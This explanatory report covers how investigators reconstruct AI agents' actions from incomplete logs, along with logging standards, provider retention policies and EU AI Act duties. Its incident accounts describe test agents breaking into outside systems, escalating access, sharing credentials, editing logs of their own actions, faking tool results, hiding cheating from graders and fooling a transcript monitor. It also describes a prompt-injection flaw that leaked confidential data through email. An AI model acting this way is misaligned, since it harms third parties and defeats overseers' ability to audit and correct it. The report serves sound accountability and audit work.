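# Reconstructing what an AI system did from incomplete logs: record retention and audit design

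## What records does an AI agent's run leave, and why do they have gaps?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, manage files, make purchases and test the security of computer systems, and an agent can work for hours without a person reading along. When an agent causes harm or breaks a rule, investigators have to work out what it did from the surviving records, and some are usually missing. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside investigators received about 1,300 detailed records of agents' work, and most seemed to lack a small part of what the agent had done, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent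 organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### The records of a single action

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space in its cloud storage, and the agent deletes a file the company still needed. The agent's work on that task, from start to finish, is called a run. The agent's model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot delete anything by itself. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness (or scaffolding), passes text to it, executes the actions it requests and returns the results.

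The deletion begins when the harness gives the model the company's request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model writes out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, for instance that the file is two years old and looks like a duplicate backup. It then writes a request to run a delete command on the file, and the harness carries it out. Each such action is a tool call. The command runs on a machine that contacts the storage service over the network, and the service removes the file and sends back a confirmation. The harness passes the confirmation to the model, which goes on to its next step. The instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results, in order, make up the transcript of the run.

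Several companies and machines had a part in this, and each can keep its own record.

The model provider, the company that runs the model, can store all the text that the model receives and produces. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that people outside the developer may not have access to some of this text, particularly the chain of thought. The provider's record contains the request to delete the file, but the provider's only evidence that the file was deleted is the confirmation that the harness passed back.

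The harness can log the exact command, its output, any error code and the result of any safety filter. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep these logs separately for each component, so that investigators can tell which one caused a failure. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the harness didn't pass on all the error messages. An investigator who had only the model's output would probably attribute the failure to bad reasoning.

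Below the harness, monitoring software on the host machine and its network can record which programs started and which connections they opened. These records matter most for actions that no tool call directly contains. For example, an agent can start a background program and leave it running. METR traced one message in the Hugging Face case to such a program, which posted it about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript stops. Network records also commonly trigger alarms. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep (a program trying one network entry point after another) inside its research environment. The alert covered only the traffic, so staff had to trace the traffic back to a security test that agents were taking.

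The storage service that the agent acted on may also keep an access log, which typically records the time, the file name, the credential that authorised the deletion and whether the deletion succeeded. An investigator will want this log early because the agent's operator did not write it. Hugging Face first noticed the July attack in its own security data and then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

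Finally, outside parties may hold traces of other things the agent used, such as a file-sharing site or a rented machine. These can be the best records. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs on a code sandbox, a separate environment for running programs, that the agent had used. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and the match helped the two companies see that they were looking at the same incident.

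### Which record settles which question

An investigator of the deleted file has five things to find out, and no single record is the best source for all of them.

| Question | Where to look first | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The service's access log, then the harness's record of the command | The log may contain the deletion but no copy of the file |
| When? | The service's log or the host's log | A transcript may give the order of actions without a time for each |
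| Which agent did it? | The run's identifier in the harness, matched to the credential in the service's log | Several agents may share one credential |
| Who told it to? | The full input text, at the provider or in the harness | The instruction may have come from a web page or email that the agent read |
| What reason did it give? | The chain of thought | The reason may not be the cause |

The problems in the second and third rows both occurred in the Hugging Face case. The transcripts that METR received had only approximate start and end times, so its staff had to estimate when each action took place. Before the attack, many workloads in OpenAI's research environment used the same credential, by design, to reach the internal store from which agents installed software. An entry under that credential in the store's log could have come from any agent that held it.

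The instruction that caused the harm may not have come from the person who typed the request. In 2025 researchers reported a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data when it read the email. A log of user requests alone would contain nothing suspicious, and the public advisories describe the flaw only in outline. Ezell and colleagues argue that an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning and the output to find out why the assistant complied.

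### Why a stated reason is evidence and not proof

The chain of thought is the text a model produces on the way to an action. It reads like an explanation of the action, and it is often useful. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's models wrote out a plan to cheat on a test before they cheated. But nothing guarantees that the chain of thought contains what led to the action, and training can make it less complete. If developers penalise a model for reasoning about cheating, the model may learn to leave the reasoning out and cheat anyway.

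In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests, after a misconfiguration left the test machines connected to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. Its chain of thought repeatedly described the internet around it as a simulation, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) accepted this as the model's belief. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic withdrew the claim, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about belief from the model's own statements.

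Two experiments prompted the change of mind. In one, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run on its own and asked whether a real or a simulated system had produced it. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly written this in its chain of thought in only three cases, about 1%. The other experiment restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, with the preceding text changed to make the internet look more plainly real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the stated belief had been driving the action, the share that went ahead should have changed too.

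That is fairly strong evidence against taking the stated reason at face value, though it doesn't make the reason worthless. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by that route in every continuation. Anthropic also found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. The belief may therefore have played some part, but no one could have determined how large a part from the chain of thought alone.

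An investigator should check the agent's stated reason for deleting the file against its tool calls. If the agent wrote that the file was a duplicate, the transcript should contain a step in which it compared the two files. If that step is missing, the investigator has found that the agent gave a reason it had not checked.

### Six kinds of gap

Any of these records can be incomplete, and it helps to know in which way.

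- Nobody recorded the event. Where an agent's log consists of browser snapshots, Ezell and colleagues note, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.
- The system records only a sample. A busy storage service that logs one request in a hundred will most likely have no entry for the deletion.
- The record stops early, or a container reset wiped part of it. A container is the closed-off environment in which an agent runs its commands, and a reset returns it to an earlier state; METR estimates that resets cost it 3 to 4% of the activity it wanted to see.
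- Somebody deleted the record on schedule. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, Ezell and colleagues report, so an ordinary record would be gone if the harm came to light on day 40.
- Somebody, or the agent itself, altered the record. METR estimates that over 7% of its transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately faked, all of them small experiments and easy to spot.
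- The record exists, and its holder will not share it. In July Anthropic promised to publish one transcript of its incidents and held back the others for the time being, to protect the organisations affected.

How much a gap matters depends on whether another record contains the same information. Actions tend to leave several traces. If a reset wipes the part of the transcript that shows the deletion, the storage service may still have a record of it, and the company will notice that the file is gone. Evidence of the agent's reasons is harder to replace. The chain of thought exists at the provider and perhaps in the harness, but the storage service never receives it. Some providers also agree to store nothing by default for approved customers, and then the customer's harness may hold the only copy. Investigators with poor records can therefore usually be more confident about what happened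 than about why.

Separate records also help against alteration, provided that the agent can reach only some of them. Agents in the Hugging Face case found log files of their own actions and often edited them. The edits did not affect the transcripts that METR read, because OpenAI had logged those by a different mechanism. The faked tool calls were a harder problem because the agents interfered with the command while it ran, so the harness logged the result it received even though the command had never produced it.

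Unlike other missing records, a withheld record can still be handed over. Outside investigators would need much more than transcripts. The Decoder reports that METR's list includes complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct an incident, interviews with staff, and permission to run the models involved.

### Three tasks for the same records

People go to these records for three different purposes, and the same gap does different damage in each.

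One purpose is to reconstruct a single incident. The investigator starts from a known harm and works backwards. The number of runs is limited, so it is worth collecting every layer of record for each run and checking the layers against one another. Because the investigator knows the outline of what happened, they can often tell roughly where the records have gaps.

Investigators can also search old records for incidents that nobody has noticed. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. Without the old transcripts, the break-ins might never have been discovered.

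A search of this kind can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first one did. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set the search had missed that also involved internet access. It contained a fourth incident, from that January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this pass flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the four again is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search, so they are a weak test of whether it would find a fifth of a different kind.

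The remaining task is to audit routine runs, where nobody suspects anything in particular. An auditor checks some runs while their records are fresh, partly to catch bad runs early and partly to estimate how common they are. The auditor has to decide how many runs to check, which ones, and how closely to read them. Gaps in the records distort the estimate, especially if bad runs are more likely than good ones to lose their records, as they would be if an agent's tampering crashed its own container.

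The chain of thought can also mislead an auditor. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts after the fact, on the runs from its own incidents. In the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model insisted in its reasoning that everything was simulated. With the chain of thought removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. It also flagged a run by another Claude model, but would probably have missed it if that model had not written about the harm it was causing. An auditor who always removes the reasoning, or always keeps it, would therefore miss some runs.

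## What must each record contain for an action to be traced later?

Investigators can use only what someone chose to record before the incident. Different causes leave evidence in different records, so it is easier to choose what to record with the possible causes in mind. Ezell and colleagues adapt a method from aviation accident analysis to sort these causes into three kinds, and they list the records that help to establish each.

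### Which records point to which cause

A system factor is a fault in how the developer built or configured the agent, so it can affect every run. It may lie in the training data, the training method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the harness. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its developer, xAI, attributed this to a change in the system prompt. An investigator with every version of the prompt could find such a change quickly, but would have to guess at it from the conversations alone. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep system prompts, logs from each part of the harness, the harness code, system documentation and a change log for every model version. Even a good change log may not identify the cause. When an update in April 2025 caused OpenAI's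 GPT-4o to flatter its users, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to produce the behavior.

A contextual factor lies in the task or its surroundings, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders, but gives generic advice when the order system refuses further requests. To identify such a cause, an investigator needs the user's prompt, the outside text that the model received, and information about the tool: its version, what it allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, which errors it returned, and its state before and after use. Users may hold some of this information, such as their browser settings, and developers would have to ask them for it.

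The third kind is a cognitive error, a mistake in how the agent handled what was in front of it. The term doesn't assume that agents think as people do. It covers visible flaws at four stages, which are easy to illustrate with the agent from the previous section that deleted a file its company still needed:

- Observation: the agent overlooked that somebody had opened the file the day before.
- Understanding: it registered the date, but took the file for a duplicate.
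- Decision-making: it had identified the file as the only copy and deleted it anyway to free up space.
- Action execution: it meant to delete a different file and wrote the wrong path.

All four leave the same entry in the storage service's log. The model's chain of thought, responses and actions, with their times and identifiers, help to tell them apart. These records also help in investigating system and contextual factors. So do the model's exact settings and access to the model itself, mainly because they let an investigator try to repeat the run.

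One incident can have causes of all three kinds. In the EchoLeak case, the attacker's email was a contextual factor, the harness's failure to filter it was a system factor, and the model may have made a cognitive error in treating the email as a trusted request. An investigator who kept only one kind of record would probably stop after finding one cause.

### A minimum record for one tool call

Much of that long list describes the system as a whole. A much shorter record is nearly enough to trace a single tool call. Suppose the agent that was asked to free up storage space hands part of the job to a second agent, which deletes the file. The harness could record nine things.

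| Field | In the example | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and agent identifier | Run 4471, agent 2 | Which of several identical agents acted, and what else did it do? |
| Parent agent | Agent 1 | Did the agent take on this task itself, or did another agent assign it? |
| Model version | The exact version that answered | Did a recent update cause the fault, and which other runs used it? |
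| Full input, or a hash of it | Instructions, file list, any email the agent read | What had the agent been told, and by whom? |
| Tool call | The delete command with the full file path | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Result | "1 file deleted" | Did the action succeed, and what did the agent learn from it? |
| Credential used | A key issued to agent 2 for this run | Whose authority did the agent use, and which entries in the service's log are its own? |
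| Time | 14:00:05 UTC, by the harness's clock | What came before and after, and where in the other logs should one look? |
| Environment version | A hash of the container image and tools | Did the command do what it normally does? |

Each record needs a separate field for the result, because a logged request doesn't show whether the action succeeded. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent used a stolen credential to try to read secrets from the system that manages the company's servers, and the system denied the request. An investigator who saw only the tool call might conclude that the agent had stolen the secrets.

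A product name is too vague to identify the model version. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, has separate fields in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* for the model that an application requested and the model that answered. In its examples, the request is for "gpt-4" and the answer comes from "gpt-4-0613". OpenAI found that two of its models took part in the Hugging Face attack and that an internal research model did most of the work, which nobody could have established without knowing which model each agent ran on.

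Names are even less reliable for identifying the environment. A container starts from an image, a package of files prepared in advance. On 9 July 2026 an agent at OpenAI began trying to replace a trusted image in an internal store with its own, under the same name. OpenAI confirmed the substitution and found no evidence that any workload had run the false image. If one had, a log containing only the image's name would have looked normal, but a hash of the image, a short fingerprint that changes if the files change, would have differed from the trusted image's hash.

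Hashes are less useful for the input. Developers may prefer to store a hash because the full text can contain personal data, and an investigator can use the hash to confirm that a surviving copy matches what the agent received. But nobody can turn a hash back into the text, so if the user has deleted the email that misled the agent, an investigator can't recover its contents from the hash. A single hash of the whole input also matches only if the investigator can rebuild every character of it. It is better to hash the system prompt, the user's request and each outside document separately, so that an investigator can still check the rest if one document is lost.

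### Should developers keep the chain of thought?

The table leaves out the chain of thought because an investigator can trace an action without it. Deciding whether to retain the chain of thought anyway is harder.

The best argument for keeping a model's reasoning comes from OpenAI's own investigation. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and outputs from millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for unintended tools during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Agents had also tried to erase or alter their outputs so that automated graders wouldn't notice cheating, and they were very explicit about this in their reasoning. Some of this behavior would have been visible in the tool calls, but the purpose of an odd-looking command is much harder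 to recover from the command alone. OpenAI only knew what to look for after the attack, so it could only search reasoning it had already recorded.

However, reasoning text can repeat a user's private information, and storing it costs money. Ezell and colleagues add that companies are uncertain about their liability for what they document, which can discourage them from keeping thorough records. A stored chain of thought may also contain passwords or working attack methods, which makes the archive a target for theft. Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 also showed that the reasoning can mislead readers.

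The last objection is a reason to read the text sceptically, but not to delete it. Most of the others are about who can see the text. Ezell and colleagues propose redacted logs in incident reports and fuller ones for investigators who need them, which would address much of this concern. For agents that act through tools, the case for keeping the chain of thought for at least a limited time therefore seems stronger. The chain of thought should be stored in a separate field so that an auditor can read a run both with and without it. Confidential work such as handling medical files may be an exception, but a company that makes it gives up most of its evidence about why an agent acted.

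### Joining records from different layers

Complete records in the harness and the storage service are of little use if nobody can match them. The usual solution is to give each piece of work an identifier and pass it along. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a log entry of this kind for calls between agents. It contains identifiers for the whole workflow, the current task and the task that called it, along with both agents' identities, the permissions used, the time and the outcome.

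In the example, agent 1's task might be labeled A. Agent 1 calls agent 2, whose task, B, is recorded with A as its parent. The harness then sends the deletion to the storage service as request C, with B as its parent, and the service records C and its parent in its own log. An investigator who starts from the missing file can follow the chain from C to B to A and reach the company's original request. The chain is still useful if the record of B has disappeared, because the entry for C lists B as its parent, which shows the investigator that a record is missing and roughly where it belongs.

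Many systems record less than this. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call but doesn't mention A. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which the whole chain can be recovered. If 150 of 200 actions can be traced to the person who requested them, the share is 75%. A company could run this test on its own logs before an incident. *SARC* (2026) warns about summaries. If the main agent's log reduces a second agent's work to "the agent decided X", nobody can later tell whether the second agent made the decision or carried out someone else's.

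The chain of records is most likely to break between organisations. According to *AI Identity* (2026), when an agent at one organisation delegates to an agent at a second, which delegates to a third, no standard ensures that the three sets of logs are consistent or even in compatible formats. Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match entries by credential, file name and time.

Matching records by time is unreliable when clocks disagree. Suppose that by the harness's clock the deletion request went out at 14:00:05 and the confirmation came back at 14:00:07, while the storage service recorded the deletion at 14:00:41. The service must have deleted the file between the request and the confirmation, so its clock was 34 to 36 seconds ahead. Suppose the service's log also contains a notice from the file's owner, "do not delete", posted at 14:00:38. By the harness's clock, the notice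 was posted between 14:00:02 and 14:00:04, before the request, although the uncorrected timestamps put it 33 seconds after. The agent's full input is still needed to determine whether the notice had reached the agent.

The correction assumes that the gap between the clocks stayed the same over those few seconds. The gap may drift over days, so an investigator should repeat the comparison at several points. It also helps if every system records times in UTC, as OpenAI's timeline of the attack does. If times are missing, an investigator may have to recover them from other evidence, which is slower and less exact.

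When clocks are too inaccurate to show the order of events, cause and effect can still put some of them in order. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport set out the rules in 1978. Events within one process happen in the order the process performs them, and sending a message comes before receiving it. If one event comes before a second, and the second before a third, then the first comes before the third. If no such chain connects two events, these rules don't determine which came first.

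On 10 July, for example, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a message board that OpenAI's agents had improvised. If another agent's transcript contains that message followed by a login with one of the credentials, the posting came before the login, regardless of the timestamps. If the transcript contains only the login, the order is unknown, because the credentials were public and the second agent might have found them by itself.

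### When a credential does not identify the agent

Attribution was also lost on the message board, which ran inside Artifactory, the internal software store that many of OpenAI's research workloads accessed with one shared credential. Agents used that credential to leave notes for one another without breaking into anything. On 26 June, they exploited a flaw to turn the credential into administrator access.

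If an investigator finds one of those notes in the store's log under the shared credential, they need another record to learn which agent wrote it, such as the network address of the container that connected or a transcript containing the same text. OpenAI evidently had evidence of this kind, because its report attributes the creation of a lasting user account on 26 June to an agent running the research model, and the credential alone couldn't have identified that agent. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July.

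*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of problem the attribution gap, in which the system accepts a call as genuine but nobody can connect it to a task that a person authorised. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. It infers that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this accountability. That inference is too strong, because an organisation that could trace actions in nine of its ten environments would still be among the other 72%.

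When an agent uses its user's login, the service logs the agent's actions as if the user had performed them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out this problem and proposes a credential that names both the person who delegated the task and the agent that carries it out. The JWT, a common format for login tokens, already has a field for the agent's name.

The broader idea of giving agents identifiers goes back at least to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), which considered three measures: identifiers that indicate whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and which one, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Unlike a watermark, which marks only what a model writes or draws, an identifier would also cover an agent's use of outside tools and services. Later proposals are more specific. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*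 (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish individual agents, because a label for the model or type of agent cannot separate identical copies, which was also the problem with the shared credential.

Separate credentials help only if agents can't share them, and the agents at OpenAI shared them freely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for credentials that are limited in scope and time and that agents cannot transfer. Under its proposal, model developers would supply verifiable information about the model and report major changes to it, agent developers would build the systems that issue credentials, and deployers would manage the credentials in use.

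Little of this was in routine use by 2026. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to tell whether such schemes would be practical at scale. According to *AI Identity*, no protocol as of April 2026 could prove which person had authorised a particular action once it had been delegated three or four times. Under one proposed fix, the parties would sign each delegation so that anyone in the chain could verify it, but this had not reached production.

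### Logging standards in 2026

If every company named its fields differently, even complete logs would be slow to combine. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are an attempt at a common vocabulary. They describe each operation, such as calling a model or running a tool, as a "span" and define fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, and the model and its settings.

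Following the conventions doesn't guarantee a traceable record. For a call to an agent, they always require the operation type and provider name, but require agent identifiers only when available. Recording the model's instructions and the messages it received is optional, so an application can comply without storing any of the text an investigator would need to find a hidden instruction. Leaving this text out by default can help protect privacy, but whoever deploys an agent should decide deliberately whether to store it.

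The vocabulary is also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in each version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the provider. OpenTelemetry says programs built on version 1.36 or earlier should not switch to newer versions by default, so two logs can both follow the conventions but use different names for the same thing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved the AI conventions into their own repository in June 2026, and as of 21 August they were still marked as in development and had no official release.

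The formal international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. ISO/IEC put the draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), to a vote from November 2025 to February 2026. It covers AI systems in general and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, contains common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logged events. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that it was at the final-draft stage as of 5 June 2026. A companion European standard, meant to connect the technical work to the logging duties in the EU's AI Act, entered its public enquiry only on 28 May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives its planned publication date as 30 May 2027. Companies that deploy agents before then will largely have to choose their own log fields.

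## How long do AI companies keep records, and what does the law require?

For most uses of AI agents, no law determines how long logs are kept. That depends on the policy of the company that holds them and its agreement with the customer.

### Retention periods at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The three companies publish separate rules for consumers and for businesses. The consumer periods in the table come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Developers usually reach a model through an API, an interface for programs, and the periods for this traffic come from OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Google Cloud customers have their own rules, in *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models"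 or "Advanced AI"*. The dates are those of the policy versions.

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days (Nov 2026) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training (July 2026) | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit (May 2026) |
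| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days (Nov 2026) | Up to 30 days on business plans (June 2026) | 72 hours (May 2026) |
| API traffic | Up to 30 days (Nov 2026) | Up to 30 days (June 2026) | 55 days for the Gemini API (April 2026) |
| Content flagged for misuse | Longer than 30 days if needed to prevent harm, with no stated limit (Nov 2026) | Up to 2 years, and the classifier's scores up to 7 years (June and July 2026) | Up to 90 days on Google Cloud (Nov 2026) |
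| Zero retention | For approved business customers (Nov 2026) | By agreement, with limits for the most capable models (Nov 2026) | For approved API projects (May 2026); on Google Cloud, by avoiding certain features (Nov 2026) |

Users of consumer AI products mostly control how long their chats are kept. Someone who used ChatGPT to do harm can delete the chat the same evening, and OpenAI will normally erase its copy within 30 days. If Google's human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years even if the user deletes it, but first disconnects it from the user's account. An investigator who found such a chat might not be able to tell whose it was.

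Anthropic's two-year retention period for flagged content is generous, but it applies only if an automated system detects the problem at the time. If no classifier detects a harmful run, Anthropic keeps the text for the usual 30 days. Anthropic also keeps the classifier's scores longer than the text, so three years after an incident, an investigator might learn that a classifier had rated a conversation as dangerous but be unable to read it.

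The same model can leave different records depending on how the customer reaches it. Through the Gemini API, Google keeps every prompt and response for 55 days. On Google Cloud, for most of its own models, it may store only the prompts its classifiers flag as suspicious, and customers who have negotiated a master agreement are exempt by default. Developers may also have their own logs. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, the Gemini API turns these logs on by default for some kinds of call, and from 26 October 2026 for more kinds in new projects. Google deletes them after 55 days unless the developer changes the setting.

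Agents complicate this further because they use several services in one run. At OpenAI, the stored state of an agent session lasts until the customer deletes it, but the files in a hosted container disappear when the container expires. If the agent calls another company's tool, that company's policy applies to whatever the agent sent. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists still shorter periods as of November 2026, including seven days for the sessions of its Deep Research agent and three days for the queries behind a Google search. CodeMender, an agent that looks for and fixes software faults, clears the source code it worked on within seconds of finishing. Records from a single run can therefore disappear on different days, and the agent's working files may go first.

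### What zero retention leaves behind

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider doesn't keep the customer's prompts or the model's responses after it has processed the request. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because they handle other people's secrets. Consumer plans at OpenAI never had it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out. The contracts have several exceptions, and an investigator should know them before giving up on the provider:

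- OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material. It keeps any that its classifier flags, because US law requires it to report them.
- OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. In one variant its staff may then read the content that classifiers flag. In another it keeps encrypted logs that staff may not read unless the law requires it.
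- Some features store data whatever the contract provides. They include agent sessions at OpenAI and, at Google, answers that draw on Google Search or Google Maps.
- Google Cloud still records the amount of text processed and the response times when a customer uses OpenAI's models with zero retention. Such figures might show that an agent was busy at three in the morning, though not what it was doing.

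The last kind of trace contains less information on the Gemini API. Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* says that Google removes the text and any identifying details, such as IP addresses, before it writes the log entry.

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to end zero retention for its most capable models by requiring every customer of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to accept 30 days of data storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the purpose was to detect misuse. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A filter that checks one request at a time can miss the pattern, and a provider that has deleted the earlier requests can't go back and look for it.

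Many business customers accepted this argument but still couldn't use the models. Regulated companies must control who holds certain data, and some would have had to notify all their customers about a new holder. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). In August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep the option, and previewed a system that looks for misuse across many requests without giving its staff access to the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented it as a direct contrast with Anthropic's policy. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system.

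In both designs, the customer can store prompts and responses in its own cloud account, where the provider's software scans them. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of an alert. Anthropic's system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, sends alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic planned to release it in phases from autumn 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default retention period, with temporary zero retention for eligible customers who use the Fable models in their internal applications.

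This arrangement is better for investigators than plain zero retention because a full record can exist, but the customer holds it. The customer has good reason to hand it over if a thief used its stolen password, but may prefer not to if its own employees caused the harm. The provider has no copy to compare with the customer's.

### Records of training and testing

The published retention rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cover customers' and users' data. None sets a retention period for transcripts of the company's own training and evaluation runs, so none covers the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

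Anthropic evidently keeps some transcripts for months, because those from its January incident still existed when it found them in August 2026. OpenAI also had records of past runs to review after the attack. Outsiders cannot know when either company deletes such records, or whether it would have to tell anyone if it shortened the retention period.

The privacy argument against keeping records is weakest for internal transcripts, because most of them contain little about any customer. Storing them still costs money, and they could still be stolen.

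### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules of the laws considered here, though most of those rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, along with safety components of products such as medical devices. Under the Act, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market is the "provider", and the organisation that uses it is the "deployer".

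| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation, quality-management records and the declaration of conformity for 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
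| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months; tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days at most, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted |

Providers must keep the documentation covered by Article 18 for ten years, but the legal minimum for logs is six months. The documentation describes how the provider designed and tested the system. It wouldn't show which file an agent deleted on a given afternoon, so an investigator needs the logs for that.

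Article 12 requires records of events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and let the deployer oversee its operation, but it doesn't clearly require a record of every tool call. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those records must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of an agent that screens job applications would have to work out which actions count as relevant events, or wait for the technical standards.

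The phrase "under its control" also matters. Suppose a recruitment company builds a screening agent on a model it accesses through an API. The recruitment company is normally the provider of the high-risk system, so it must keep the logs for six months. The company behind the model could still delete its own copy after 30 days, and a recruitment company that relied on that copy would be in breach by the second month.

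Besides setting reporting deadlines, Article 73 helps investigators by protecting the AI system itself as evidence. The provider must investigate a serious incident without delay, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A provider that replaced the model and wiped its environment before informing them could break this rule even if it met the reporting deadline.

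Most of this is not yet in effect. The logging, documentation and deployer duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, usually called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a separate chapter of the Act, whose general starting date was 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were also postponed, so it probably has little practical effect before the end of 2027.

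Even then, Articles 12 and 19 won't apply to most ordinary coding or office agents, because they aren't high-risk. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, the stage at which the attack on Hugging Face began.

### The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

Separate duties have applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable models must track, document and report serious incidents. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets specific periods for these duties. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it.

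Signatories to the code keep their model documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. For a serious incident, they collect the dates, the chain of events, the model's outputs and, as far as possible, the cause, and keep these records for at least five years. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code requires companies to keep what they gather after learning of an incident, but it doesn't require them to log every action beforehand. If an agent's transcript has been deleted by the time anyone notices the harm, the incident records won't include it.

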